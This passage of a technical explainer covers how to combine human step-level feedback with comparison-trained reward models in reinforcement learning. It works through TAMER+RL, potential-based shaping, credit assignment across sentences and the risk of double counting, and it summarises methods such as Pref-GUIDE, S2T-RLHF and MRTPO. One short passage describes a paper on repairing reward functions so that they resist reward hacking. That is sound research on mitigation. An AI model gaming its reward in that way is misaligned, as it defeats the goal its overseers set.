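| Biased action choice (action biasing) | Use Q + β · H only to choose actions |
| Shared control (control sharing) | With probability β, take the action that H rates highest |

Suppose the robot arm is holding the cup in front of the lamp. It estimates a value of 0.7 for swinging sideways and 0.6 for lifting the cup over the lamp. Lifting would succeed nine times in ten, but the arm has rarely tried it, so its estimate is too low. The trainer's model gives lifting +1 and swinging −1. With biased action choice and β = 0.2, the arm compares 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 with 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and lifts the cup. It then learns from the actual outcomes, so its estimate for lifting rises towards 0.9.

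If the trainer is wrong, the estimate for lifting stays at 0.6. If β shrinks by 2% after every episode, the bias falls below the 0.1 gap after 69 episodes, and the arm goes back to swinging. If the trainer's approval is instead added to the reward, it becomes part of the value estimates, and the arm has to unlearn it as β falls.

### What TAMER+RL found

The 2010 experiments used mountain car, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The car loses one point at each time step. Knox and Stone took two models of step feedback from an earlier study with 19 trainers, one from a trainer near the middle of the group and one from the best trainer. In the methods with a fading weight, β fell by 2% per episode, to 13% of its starting value after 100 episodes and almost zero after 500.

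Biased action choice collected the most reward over 500 episodes with both trainers' models, followed by shared control. Only these two collected more than an agent that simply followed the best trainer's model. Most of the combinations that ended up better than SARSA(λ) after 500 episodes were still better when SARSA(λ) was given 1,000, so the benefit was more than faster learning.

The initial value estimates also affected performance. SARSA(λ) alone did best when every action started with an estimate of 0, which is optimistic in a task where all rewards are negative. But trying an action lowers its optimistic estimate, so a bias towards the trainer's preferred actions lowers their estimates first and makes the untried bad actions look better. Nearly all the combinations did better with initial estimates of about −120, roughly the return of a decent policy. A reward learned from comparisons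 has no natural zero, so anyone using one should check whether the initial estimates are high or low relative to typical returns.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) repeated the test on mountain car and added cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. They counted a method as fully successful only if it beat both SARSA(λ) and the trainer's model in both total reward and final performance.

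| Entry point | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Biased action choice | Full success | Full success |
| Shared control | Full success | Full success |
| Altered action values | Partial success | Full success, but significantly less reward than the two above |
| Added reward | Partial success | No significant effect, even at the best weight |

Knox and Stone also varied the weight β, because choosing the best weight after the fact hides how hard it is to set. They compared how each method did at its worst weight, how wide the range of helpful weights was, and whether one weight worked on both tasks. Biased action choice and shared control again did best, and added reward did worst. They conclude that step feedback helps more the more directly it affects the choice of actions and the less it affects the updates to Q. Added reward was the most common proposal at the time, but it guides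 exploration only indirectly.

The two best methods need very different weights. In a later experiment, Knox and Stone set the maximum β for biased action choice to 100 on mountain car and 200 on cart pole, because the bias has to be large enough to affect a choice between action values that can be in the hundreds. For shared control, the maximum was 2 on mountain car and 1 on cart pole. There, β is the probability that the agent takes the action the trainer's model rates highest, so at 1 or above the agent always takes it. Because β is a probability in shared control, it doesn't depend on the units of the reward. This is useful with a learned reward, whose units are arbitrary.

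### Letting the trainer step in at any time

A fixed schedule for β assumes that the trainer has finished before reinforcement learning begins. In the later experiment, a trainer could intervene during learning, so β had to depend on where the trainer had recently given feedback. The algorithm describes each state by a set of features with strengths f(i), and keeps a trace e(i) between 0 and 1 for each feature. A trace rises while the trainer is training in states with that feature and decays otherwise. The weight is

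β = c · Σ e(i) · f(i) / Σ f(i)

where c is the maximum. If the current state has two features with strengths 0.8 and 0.2, and their traces are 1 and 0, the step feedback gets 80% of its maximum weight. In a part of the task where nobody has given feedback, it gets none.

Both biased action choice and shared control appeared to beat SARSA(λ) in this setting. The weakest result came from shared control on cart pole when training began after 25 episodes, and even there the agent received almost twice as much reward as with SARSA(λ). But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and one of the two researchers was the trainer. Giving step feedback more weight where it is recent still seems sensible, especially as trainers' standards change while the agent improves.

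### Policy shaping

Advise is a policy shaping method that multiplies the agent's own action probabilities by how likely each action is to be good. Suppose the arm would lift with probability 0.3 and swing with probability 0.7, and each label is correct with probability 0.8. One "right" label for lifting and one "wrong" label for swinging give products of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the arm lifts with probability 0.63. With three such labels for each action, it lifts with probability 0.96.

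This is closely related to biased action choice. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how much they explore. Multiplying this by the probability P that the action is good gives

exp(Q/τ) · P = exp((Q + τ · ln P) / τ)

so Advise in effect adds τ · ln P to each action's value. If the agent lowers its temperature as it learns, the bias fades too, without a separate schedule. The size of the bias also has a clear basis, because it depends on how often trainers label correctly. If they are right only half the time, P is 0.5 for every action and the labels have no effect.

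### From a given reward to a learned one

All the TAMER+RL experiments used the environment's own reward as the base reward. Knox and Stone call this reward flawless by definition, because it determines what counts as optimal behaviour. A reward learned from comparisons has errors, so applying their findings to it is an inference.

The argument against changing the value updates probably carries over to a learned reward, since it concerns how a learner estimates values, whatever the source of the reward. The argument for steering exploration is less certain to carry over. A comparison model is accurate mainly for behaviour like that in its training clips, and step feedback may lead the policy to behaviour that nobody has compared. If trainers steer an arm towards lifting the cup but every clip in the comparison data shows swinging, the model's score for a lift is unreliable. New comparisons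 should therefore include episodes that the step feedback has influenced.

Many current pipelines also have no Q function to bias. In PPO, the equivalent would be to raise the probability of approved actions while the agent collects episodes. But PPO's update assumes that the old policy produced the batch, so the update would have to use the adjusted probabilities that the agent sampled from.

### Potential-based shaping

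A fading weight keeps the goal intact only once it has faded. Potential-based shaping makes it safe to add step feedback to the reward permanently. It uses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, such as a prediction of how close the cup is to the shelf. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

F = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent is therefore rewarded for improvements in Φ. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with rewarding the current value of Φ directly. An arm that hovers above the shelf would then collect reward at every step without putting the cup down.

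Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this form never changes which policies are optimal. The proof for one episode needs only a sum. If the episode visits states s(0), s(1), …, s(N), the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s(1)) − Φ(s(0))] + γ[γΦ(s(2)) − Φ(s(1))] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s(N)) − Φ(s(N−1))] = γ^N · Φ(s(N)) − Φ(s(0))

The two terms for each visit to an intermediate state have the same discount, so they cancel, as they did for the sentence rewards in the toxicity experiment. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s(0)), whatever the agent did.

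The same sum works from any later state s, so shaping lowers the return-to-go of every action in that state by Φ(s). This holds for each possible episode and therefore also for the average:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Subtracting the same number from every action doesn't change which one is best. It doesn't change any action's advantage either.

In an example with four states and γ = 0.9, the cup is on the table (Φ = 0.2), in the gripper (Φ = 0.5), above the shelf (Φ = 0.8) or on the shelf, where the episode ends (Φ = 0). The reward learned from comparisons is 1 for the final placement.

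| Step | Comparison reward | Shaping reward | Shaping reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table to gripper | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Gripper to above the shelf | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 | 0.198 |
| Above the shelf to on the shelf | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 | −0.648 |
| Total | | | −0.200 |

Suppose the arm instead grips the cup, puts it back on the table and grips it again before going on. The five shaping rewards are 0.25, −0.32, 0.25, 0.22 and −0.80, and their discounted total is again −0.2. Without shaping, the direct route earns 0.810 and the detour 0.656. With shaping, they earn 0.610 and 0.456, so the direct route leads by 0.154 in both cases.

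The arm loses 0.8 on the last step even though it finishes the task. It would lose the same 0.8 if it dropped the cup from above the shelf and the episode ended there, but it would not earn the 1.

This is why the potential has to be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with zero potential, the agent earns 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the first, which has no reward, whenever γ is above about 0.1. The rule also applies when a time limit ends an episode. The last state then has zero potential in that episode but keeps its usual potential in episodes that continue through it.

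Shaping speeds up learning by moving information to earlier steps. Ideally, Φ equals each state's value under an optimal policy, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the first three states here. The comparison reward and the shaping reward then add up to 0 for every correct step. Putting the cup back on the table immediately gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 ≈ −0.17, so even a learner that looks only one step ahead can avoid mistakes. A bad potential can slow learning down. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so it doesn't guarantee that a partly trained policy will be as good as it would have been without shaping.

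### Turning step labels into a potential

Potential-based shaping works well with comparisons because it doesn't change which trajectory the reward model predicts people will prefer, or how strongly. If two trajectories begin in the same state, shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so the Bradley–Terry loss stays the same. In the earlier cup example, the step rewards (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2) fitted the comparison equally well. A potential of 2 after the reach and after the grip turns (0, 0, 2) into (2, 0, 0). Step labels in potential form can therefore resolve the shaping ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues identified, without contradicting any comparison.

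The labels have to describe states, though, and many step labels describe actions. One of the eight methods from 2010 used the highest rating in each state as the potential, Φ(s) = max H(s, a), and had the least influence of the eight. To see why, suppose a trainer gives +1 to the right action in every state. The highest rating is then +1 everywhere, so without discounting the shaping reward is zero at every step and everything the trainer taught is lost. Knox and Stone suggest that human feedback mostly reflects how the actions available in a state compare, and contains little information about which states are better.

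Progress labels don't have this problem, because they describe how far along the task is. Nie and colleagues, for example, derive a reward from changes in predicted progress. For labels on actions, look-ahead advice defines the potential over pairs of states and actions, and also adds it to the action values when the agent chooses an action. Knox and Stone note that, under certain conditions, this is equivalent to altering the action values as in their table. It did better than added reward on cart pole, but worse than biasing the choice alone.

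### When the comparisons are wrong

Step feedback added as a potential doesn't change how routes rank under the comparison reward, so it can neither corrupt the goal nor correct it. Suppose people compared clips from a camera that didn't show the lamp, and the comparison model scores a fast route that scrapes the lamp at 0.8 and a clean route at 0.7. Someone standing next to the robot labels every scrape as an error. If those labels enter through a potential, both routes' totals change by the same amount, and the scraping route stays ahead by 0.1 however strongly the labels penalize scraping. Using the labels to bias action choice, with a weight that fades over time, has the same limitation, because the arm ends up following the comparison reward.

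A permanent penalty of 0.3 per scrape would lower the fast route's return to 0.5 and make the clean route optimal. But if the fast route never touches the lamp and the annotator only thinks it looks dangerous, the same penalty makes the arm give up the better route. No formula avoids this dilemma, because any feedback that can improve the goal can also make it worse.

Ng and colleagues also showed that any fixed shaping reward without the potential form changes the optimal policy in at least one task. This result doesn't apply to a shaping reward with a fading weight, because that reward isn't fixed.

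The choice therefore depends on which judgement people make better:

- **Keep the goal fixed** when the people who compare episodes can see everything that matters, and the step labels are hasty, inconsistent or mostly about progress. An arm that rarely succeeds needs help finding the shelf, and a comparison of the final results shows well enough whether it did.
- **Let step labels change the goal** when they catch faults that people miss in a comparison, such as a false claim in a fluent answer or a collision outside the picture. Zhang and colleagues mention work in which people block catastrophic actions during training and the learner treats each block as feedback. It would make little sense to let such a signal fade.

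A single pipeline can use progress labels in a potential and error flags in the reward itself. To test whether the error flags belong in the reward, a team could collect pairs of episodes on which the two models disagree and ask new judges who have full information which episode is better. If the judges usually side with the step labels, the comparison reward is missing something that the step labels capture.

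Their answers are also new trajectory comparisons, so the team can use them to retrain the comparison model. Step labels then correct the goal indirectly by showing where to ask for more comparisons. This keeps a single definition of the goal, but it takes more human time, and none of the experiments above tested it.

### Live ratings turned into preferences

Work on more demanding tasks has gone back to simply adding human feedback to the reward. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), trainers gave continuous ratings from −1 to 1 by moving a mouse pointer over a window. GUIDE shifts each rating back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time, then adds it to the environment's reward without a weight. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the ratings and takes over when the trainer stops.

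Fifty people with no experience of the tasks or the algorithm trained agents in three games: bowling, searching a maze for treasure, and catching an opponent in a maze. The agents saw only images, which in the mazes showed only the area they had explored. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than the same algorithm's without human feedback, and GUIDE matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. In bowling, the difference was small.

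These results don't contradict those of TAMER+RL, because GUIDE wasn't compared with biased action choice or shared control. Adding ratings at full weight also changes the goal. In the maze games, the agent loses 1 point per step, so a rating of 1 cancels the penalty and removes much of the reason to hurry.

The 15 people with the best scores on tests of reflexes and spatial reasoning trained better agents than the group as a whole. Zhang, Ji and colleagues report a significant correlation, but the coefficient they print, 7.522, must be a mistake, because correlations cannot exceed 1.

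Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the ratings from these 50 people to train better models to stand in for the trainer. They found that the same person often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They attribute this to trainers rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to head for the goal. A model that predicts the ratings directly has to average over these changing standards.

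Pref-GUIDE instead turns the ratings into preferences between short clips:

1. Take ten consecutive clips, which cover about five seconds. Each clip consists of three images and the agent's actions.
2. Form all 45 pairs and treat the clip with the higher rating as the preferred one.
3. Count a pair as a tie if the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, or 0.1 points.
4. Train a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

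Suppose a trainer rates three clips 0.30, 0.36 and 0.55. The first two are close enough to count as a tie, and the third beats both. Ten minutes later the trainer has become stricter and rates the same behaviour −0.10, −0.04 and 0.15. The preferences are the same, but a model of the ratings would have to predict both 0.36 and −0.04 for the second clip. However, the preferences don't show whether a whole window was good or bad. If the agent spends five seconds stuck in a corner, the comparisons show only which clip was least bad.

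A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains one reward model per person and has all 50 models vote on each pair. The share of votes becomes the label for a final reward model, so a pair gets a label near 0.5 when the vote is almost evenly split.

After the trainers stopped, the agents kept learning for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the maze games. With feedback from the 15 best scorers, individual preference models beat GUIDE's predicted ratings in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, the individual models did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Voting did best with both groups, and in the maze games it also beat a reward that experts designed from distances and explored area. Ji and Chen plot these results without listing the scores, so the exact size of the gains is hard to tell.

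Voting uses feedback from 50 people, while an individual model uses feedback from only one, so some of voting's advantage could come from having more data. Ji and Chen checked this by training a single model on everyone's pairs. This model did better than voting in bowling but worse in both maze games, which suggests that keeping each trainer's feedback separate helps in harder tasks. Removing either the short windows or the ties lowered performance.

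However, Pref-GUIDE derives all its preferences from step ratings, not from people comparing clips, and the 45 pairs from each window come from only ten human judgements. The clips are also so short that a preference between them is closer to a step label than to a judgement of a whole attempt. Pref-GUIDE shows that the Bradley–Terry loss can make inconsistent live ratings more useful, but it doesn't test whether such ratings help a policy whose goal comes from real trajectory comparisons. To test that, trainers would have to rate the agent live and then compare complete episodes, and experimenters would have to vary how they use the ratings while keeping the comparison reward the same.

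## Dividing credit over time and avoiding double counting

When each sentence of an answer has a step score and the whole answer has a comparison score, the training program has to combine them into one weight per sentence for the policy update. The weights depend on whether a step score also counts for earlier sentences and on how much of the comparison score repeats what the step scores already contain.

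### Four sentences and one comparison score

Suppose a language model answers a question in four sentences, and the third is false. The weighted step scores are +0.3, +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3, and the comparison model gives the whole answer −0.5. There is no discount or baseline.

If the four step scores and the comparison score are all rewards, the program adds the comparison score at the last sentence and weights each sentence by its return-to-go. If the step scores are advantages, each counts only toward its own sentence's weight, and the program adds the comparison score to all four weights.

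| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 (false) | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Weight, read as rewards | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Weight, read as advantages | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

The comparison score lowers every weight by 0.5 under both readings, because every return-to-go includes the last reward, so the difference comes from the step scores. When read as rewards, the step scores add nothing to the false sentence's weight, because the 0.3 for the true sentence after it cancels the false sentence's −0.3. With two more true sentences at the end, the false sentence would have a weight of −0.3 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.1, and training would encourage it.

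Treating the step scores as advantages avoids this problem but ignores how a sentence affects later ones. Suppose the second sentence promises two reasons when only one exists, so the model invents the other in the third sentence. The promise led to the invented reason, but the second sentence is true and gets the same weight as the other true sentences. Its return-to-go, by contrast, includes the penalty for the invented reason.

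The right choice depends on which question the annotators answered. If they judged whether a sentence was false, their labels contain no information about later sentences, so the program has to add up the later scores to find out what the sentence led to. If they judged whether a sentence was better than usual, their labels are already advantages.

### What a value network changes

Most of the weights in the table are negative, so training would discourage true sentences along with the false one. PPO reduces this problem by using its value network to predict the remaining reward.

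Suppose the policy rarely makes mistakes. As long as every sentence so far is true, the network predicts 0.3 for each remaining sentence and 0 for the comparison score, so its predictions before the first three sentences are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6. After the third sentence, which is false, it predicts 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 if it has learnt that false sentences lower the comparison score, and 0.3 otherwise.

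The surprise at each sentence is that sentence's reward plus the new prediction minus the old one. With the better network, the third sentence has a surprise of −0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −1.1, and the others have none. With the worse network, the surprise is −0.6 at the third sentence and −0.5 at the fourth, where the comparison score is lower than the network predicted.

PPO combines these surprises using generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which shrinks later ones by a factor of λ per token. If each sentence has 20 tokens and λ = 0.95, a surprise at the end of one sentence shrinks to 36% of its size when credited to the last token of the previous sentence.

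| Prediction after the false sentence | λ | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 (false) | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows for the low comparison score | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.10 | 0 |
| | 0.95 | −0.14 | −0.39 | −1.10 | 0 |
| | 1 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Does not allow for it | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| | 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.78 | −0.50 |
| | 1 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −0.50 |

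With λ = 0, the division of credit depends entirely on the value network. The better network assigns the whole loss to the false sentence, while the worse one assigns nearly half of it to the last sentence. With λ = 1, the network's mistakes don't bias the update. Any other fourth sentence would lose the same 0.5, so on average the update doesn't change this one's probability. But the first two sentences receive the full penalty for a later error, and averaging this out takes many more answers.

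Even with step scores, the value network has to learn which sentences affect the comparison score.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, has no value network. It samples several answers to the same question and gives every token of an answer the same advantage, based on how far the answer's total reward is above or below the group's average. Basic GRPO would therefore add up the step scores and lose the information about which sentence was false.

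### Counting the same fault twice

In the example with the better value network, the policy's total penalty for the false sentence is 1.1. The step score contributes 0.6, because it is −0.3 instead of +0.3, and the comparison score contributes 0.5. But the people who compared whole answers may have noticed the false sentence too. If so, the 0.5 is already their full penalty for it, and the step score adds a second penalty for the same fault.

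Double counting can also reverse people's preferences. Suppose the answer has three four-sentence versions. One has no faults, one has the false sentence, and one is true throughout but leaves out the main point. People prefer the faultless version to the false one 62% of the time and to the incomplete one 69% of the time. They prefer the false version to the incomplete one 57% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives the versions scores of 0, −0.5 and −0.8, respectively.

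| Version | Sum of step scores | Comparison score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| One false sentence | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Main point missing | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

The incomplete version now has a higher total than the false one, although people preferred the false one. A policy trained on these totals would learn to leave out the main point rather than risk a mistake. Halving the step scores would only produce a tie and would weaken the dense signal for every other fault.

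Adding the two scores is still right for faults that people miss when they compare whole answers, because only the step score penalizes those faults.

### Fitting the comparisons around the step scores

The Bradley–Terry loss offers a way to avoid double counting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training a reward model as logistic regression on reward differences. In logistic regression, you can add a known number, called an offset, to the prediction and fit only the rest.

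Let S(y) be the sum of the weighted step scores for answer y, and let C(y) be a new comparison score. The model of people's choices is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( [S(A) − S(B)] + [C(A) − C(B)] )

Training keeps S fixed and adjusts only C. If a share p of people prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p. This happens when

C(A) − C(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) ) − [S(A) − S(B)]

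The first term on the right is the score difference an ordinary comparison model would learn, so C learns this difference minus the part the step scores already explain.

In the example, people's preference for the faultless version over the false one corresponds to a difference of 0.5. The step scores already differ by 0.6, so C gives the false version 0.1 more than the faultless one. The step scores don't differ between the faultless and incomplete versions, so C accounts for the full difference of 0.8.

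| Version | Sum of step scores | Refitted comparison score C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| One false sentence | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.7 |
| Main point missing | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |

The totals now have the order and differences implied by people's choices. In the four-sentence answer, the final score changes from −0.5 to +0.1, so the false sentence lowers the total reward by 0.5 instead of 1.1. The policy receives the penalty at the false sentence itself, and the final score makes only a small correction.

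With enough comparisons and a flexible model for C, the total always equals the ordinary comparison score, apart from a constant. The step scores then affect only the timing of the reward, as in potential-based shaping, so they can't correct the comparisons. For example, if readers never notice a certain kind of false sentence, they choose between the true and false versions at random. C then adds 0.6 to the false version's score, which cancels the step penalty. To keep the penalty, a team could show people the fact-checkers' marks when they compare answers.

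The fit of C also depends on the exact step scores used during training. If the team later doubles the weight of those scores, the false version falls 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 behind the faultless one, as it did with double counting. Rescaling S and C separately causes the same problem. Any such change requires fitting C again.

### Published methods with the same structure

A limited literature search found no method that uses human step labels as the offset. The closest match, *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), adds a learned correction to a fixed reward for robot tasks. The fixed reward is a hand-written rule, a program written by GPT-5, or a reward learned from demonstrations. The correction is a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons of short clips.

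They derive a penalty on the squared correction by assuming that the true reward is normally distributed around the fixed reward. In practice, they limit the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step instead, and rescale the fixed reward to a similar size. With few comparisons, such a penalty would keep C small and give the step scores more influence on the total.

On two simulated tasks, policies trained on the fixed reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while policies trained with the correction reached 100%. When Cao and colleagues used comparisons to fine-tune a reward learned from demonstrations, success levelled off at 20%, compared with 100% when they kept that reward fixed and learned a correction to it.

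They also reversed the sign of a fixed reward, so that it rewarded the wrong behaviour, and the correction still raised success to 100%. Comparisons can therefore completely overrule the fixed reward. This helps when the fixed reward is poor, but if it came from careful step labels, careless comparisons could overrule those too.

Nearly all the comparisons came from a program with access to the true reward. In one test, five volunteers made 400 comparisons, and policies trained with the correction learned faster than those trained with PEBBLE. The volunteers saw each clip's total reward on the screen, which may have made their choices more consistent than usual.

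*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a correction to a hand-written reward and penalises that correction selectively. If the original reward ranks a pair of trajectories as people do, the penalty pushes the correction towards zero for both. If it ranks them wrongly, the penalty applies only to the trajectory people prefer, so training mostly lowers the score of the other one. This assumes that hand-written rewards usually go wrong by being too generous to bad behaviour, and the penalties weaken over time in case that is false. With simulated preferences, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including a standard correction without the selective penalty, on a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking.

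In the earlier example, the step scores rank the incomplete version above the false one, but people prefer the false one. The selective penalty would favour lowering the incomplete version's score, which leaves the penalty for the false sentence intact. However, if people preferred a false answer because they missed the error, the selective penalty would do harm, because training would lower the true answer's score.

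### Splitting one score over sentences and tokens

Some methods create a dense signal from the comparison score alone, which avoids double counting because there is no separate step score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, split the score of a whole answer over its sentences and then over the tokens in each sentence. They use no step labels. The method works as follows:

1. Delete one word from a sentence, and record how much the reward model's score and the numerical representation of the sentence change. Repeat this with up to three different words per sentence.
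2. Use these changes to estimate an influence vector for each sentence, which describes how the score depends on its meaning.
3. Calculate each sentence's share of the total score using a formula based on Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly.
4. Use a small neural network to divide each sentence's share among its tokens. This network learns during policy training.

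If the influence vectors of two sentences are unrelated and one vector is three times as long as the other, the bargaining formula gives the sentence with the longer vector 75% of the score and the other sentence 25%. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1, so the total score stays the same. In practice, Chen and colleagues use the shares to scale the answer's overall advantage, and they limit how far any token's advantage can move from that overall value. This limit can change the average slightly.

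Because no share is negative, every sentence's score has the same sign as the whole answer's score. Suppose the shares in the four-sentence example are 10%, 10%, 70% and 10%. The comparison score of −0.5 is then split into −0.05, −0.05, −0.35 and −0.05. The false sentence gets most of the penalty, but this method can't mark the other three as good, whereas step labels can.

Chen and colleagues argue that dividing a score too finely amplifies noise. A reward model estimates human preferences imperfectly, and its errors can be large compared with the effect of one token. Suppose each estimate of a contribution is off by about 0.2. A sentence that contributes 0.5 still stands out, but if its 20 tokens share that contribution equally, each contributes 0.025, which is too small to detect. Updates based on single-token estimates would mostly follow the errors.

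They trained Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, with four ways of dividing the score. The table shows how much PPO's objective changed on average between consecutive measurements, and how far the policy moved from the original model.

| Division | Change in objective, first 1,000 steps | Change in objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | Distance from original model, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
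| None | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

These figures fit the argument but are weak evidence, because each average comes from three runs and every reported spread for the objective is larger than its average. The undivided score also kept the policy closest to the original model late in training. At a higher learning rate, the training reward under two existing token-level methods fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run, while S2T-RLHF remained stable. Chen and colleagues present this comparison as a single illustrative run.

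Other models also rated the answers somewhat higher. A larger reward model rated S2T-RLHF's answers above those from ordinary RLHF 51.1% of the time and below them 39.5% of the time. Against SCAR, a token-level method, the result was almost even, at 45.8% to 44.1%. No people compared the answers. Each training step took 81.5% longer than in ordinary RLHF, mostly because the reward model had to score all the altered answers.

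Despite the argument against fine division, dividing the score among tokens seems to help when how much each token can gain or lose is limited. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method, which does this, to the version that stopped at sentences, by 54.5% to 35.4%.

Yin and colleagues also found that sentences aren't always the best unit. They trained a separate reward model for each unit and tested the resulting policies on three benchmarks, with GPT-4 models as judges. The table shows results for two of them, with the AlpacaEval figures corrected for length. Short segments also scored highest on the third, MT-Bench.

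| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Short segment of variable length | 31.1% | 34.0% |

Their "sentences" also ended at commas and colons, so many were only clauses. With two other language models, token rewards beat whole-answer rewards on all three benchmarks, so finer division isn't always worse. When they scored each segment with a reward model trained only on whole answers, the resulting policy won 14.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, down from 18.9% before training. A comparison model trained only on complete answers is therefore a poor source of step scores.

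### Sending each reward to the tokens it concerns

A pipeline with several rewards can divide each one differently. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with MRTPO. The method builds on GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately before adding them up. GDPO gives all tokens of an answer the same advantage, even if a reward depends on only a few of them.

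MRTPO finds the relevant tokens by running the language model again on an answer that it has already written. One run includes the information behind all the rewards in the prompt, such as the correct database query or the required format. Another run leaves out the information for one reward. If this changes the model's prediction at a token, the token is probably relevant to that reward. The method measures the change using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The reward's advantage at token t is then multiplied by

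w(t) = (1 − β) + β · q(t) / q̄

where q(t) is the distance at that token, q̄ is the average distance over the answer, and β is the share of the advantage that depends on relevance. The experiments use β = 0.5. The weights average 1, so each reward keeps the same total.

Suppose the four-sentence answer has an advantage of −0.6 for accuracy and +0.5 for completeness, and the sentences are equally long. Uniform assignment gives every sentence −0.1. Now suppose the false sentence is 2.5 times as relevant to accuracy as the average sentence, and each true sentence is 0.5 times as relevant. Their accuracy weights are 1.75 and 0.75, so accuracy contributes −1.05 to the false sentence and −0.45 to each true sentence. If completeness depends equally on all four, the false sentence gets −0.55 and each true sentence gets +0.05. The average is still −0.1, but training now encourages the true sentences.

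Zhai and colleagues compared this with uniform assignment on three kinds of task. The rewards came from programs that checked the answers, not from human labels.

| Task | Model size | Uniform (GDPO) | MRTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing database queries | 3 billion parameters | 67.3% | 68.6% |
| | 7 billion | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Following detailed instructions | 4 billion | 61.4% | 62.5% |
| | 7 billion | 56.7% | 57.4% |
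| Calling software tools, live examples | 1.5 billion | 67.1% | 68.7% |
| | 3 billion | 68.9% | 69.6% |

The gains are small, and in several rows they are no larger than the variation between runs. The clearest benefit was that the policy learned the format for tool calls faster, which depends on a few tokens. After 10 training steps, the policy trained with MRTPO used the required format 97% of the time, compared with 2% for GDPO. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer.

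When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each answer, the larger model's accuracy on database queries fell from 73.2% to 71.0%, slightly below uniform assignment. The improvement therefore depends on which tokens get the credit. Using one set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%, so separate weights for each reward seem to help a little.

The search for relevant tokens is only approximate. For instructions that an answer had followed, about 30% of the total distance fell on the text that the checking program read. That text made up about a tenth of the tokens, so its share was about three times what uniform assignment would give it, but most of the distance still fell on other tokens.

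MRTPO doesn't prevent double counting. If two rewards penalise the same false sentence, it shifts more of both penalties onto that sentence. Zhai and colleagues cap the redistributed part when several rewards concentrate on the same tokens, but the total penalty still counts the error twice.

The method also requires a text that explains what each reward depends on, which a bare choice between two answers does not provide. Human span labels do not need the method, because the annotator has already marked the relevant words. If annotators gave a short reason for their choice, such as "the date is wrong", the method might find the words that the comparison score should affect. Zhai and colleagues did not test this.

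## Setting the scales of the two signals

The examples so far gave a true sentence 0.3 points and its answer a comparison score of −0.5, as if both were in the same unit. In practice, the scores come from two models trained on different labels with different losses. Before adding the scores, a team has to measure how large each tends to be and decide how much influence each should have.

### Why raw scores don't add up

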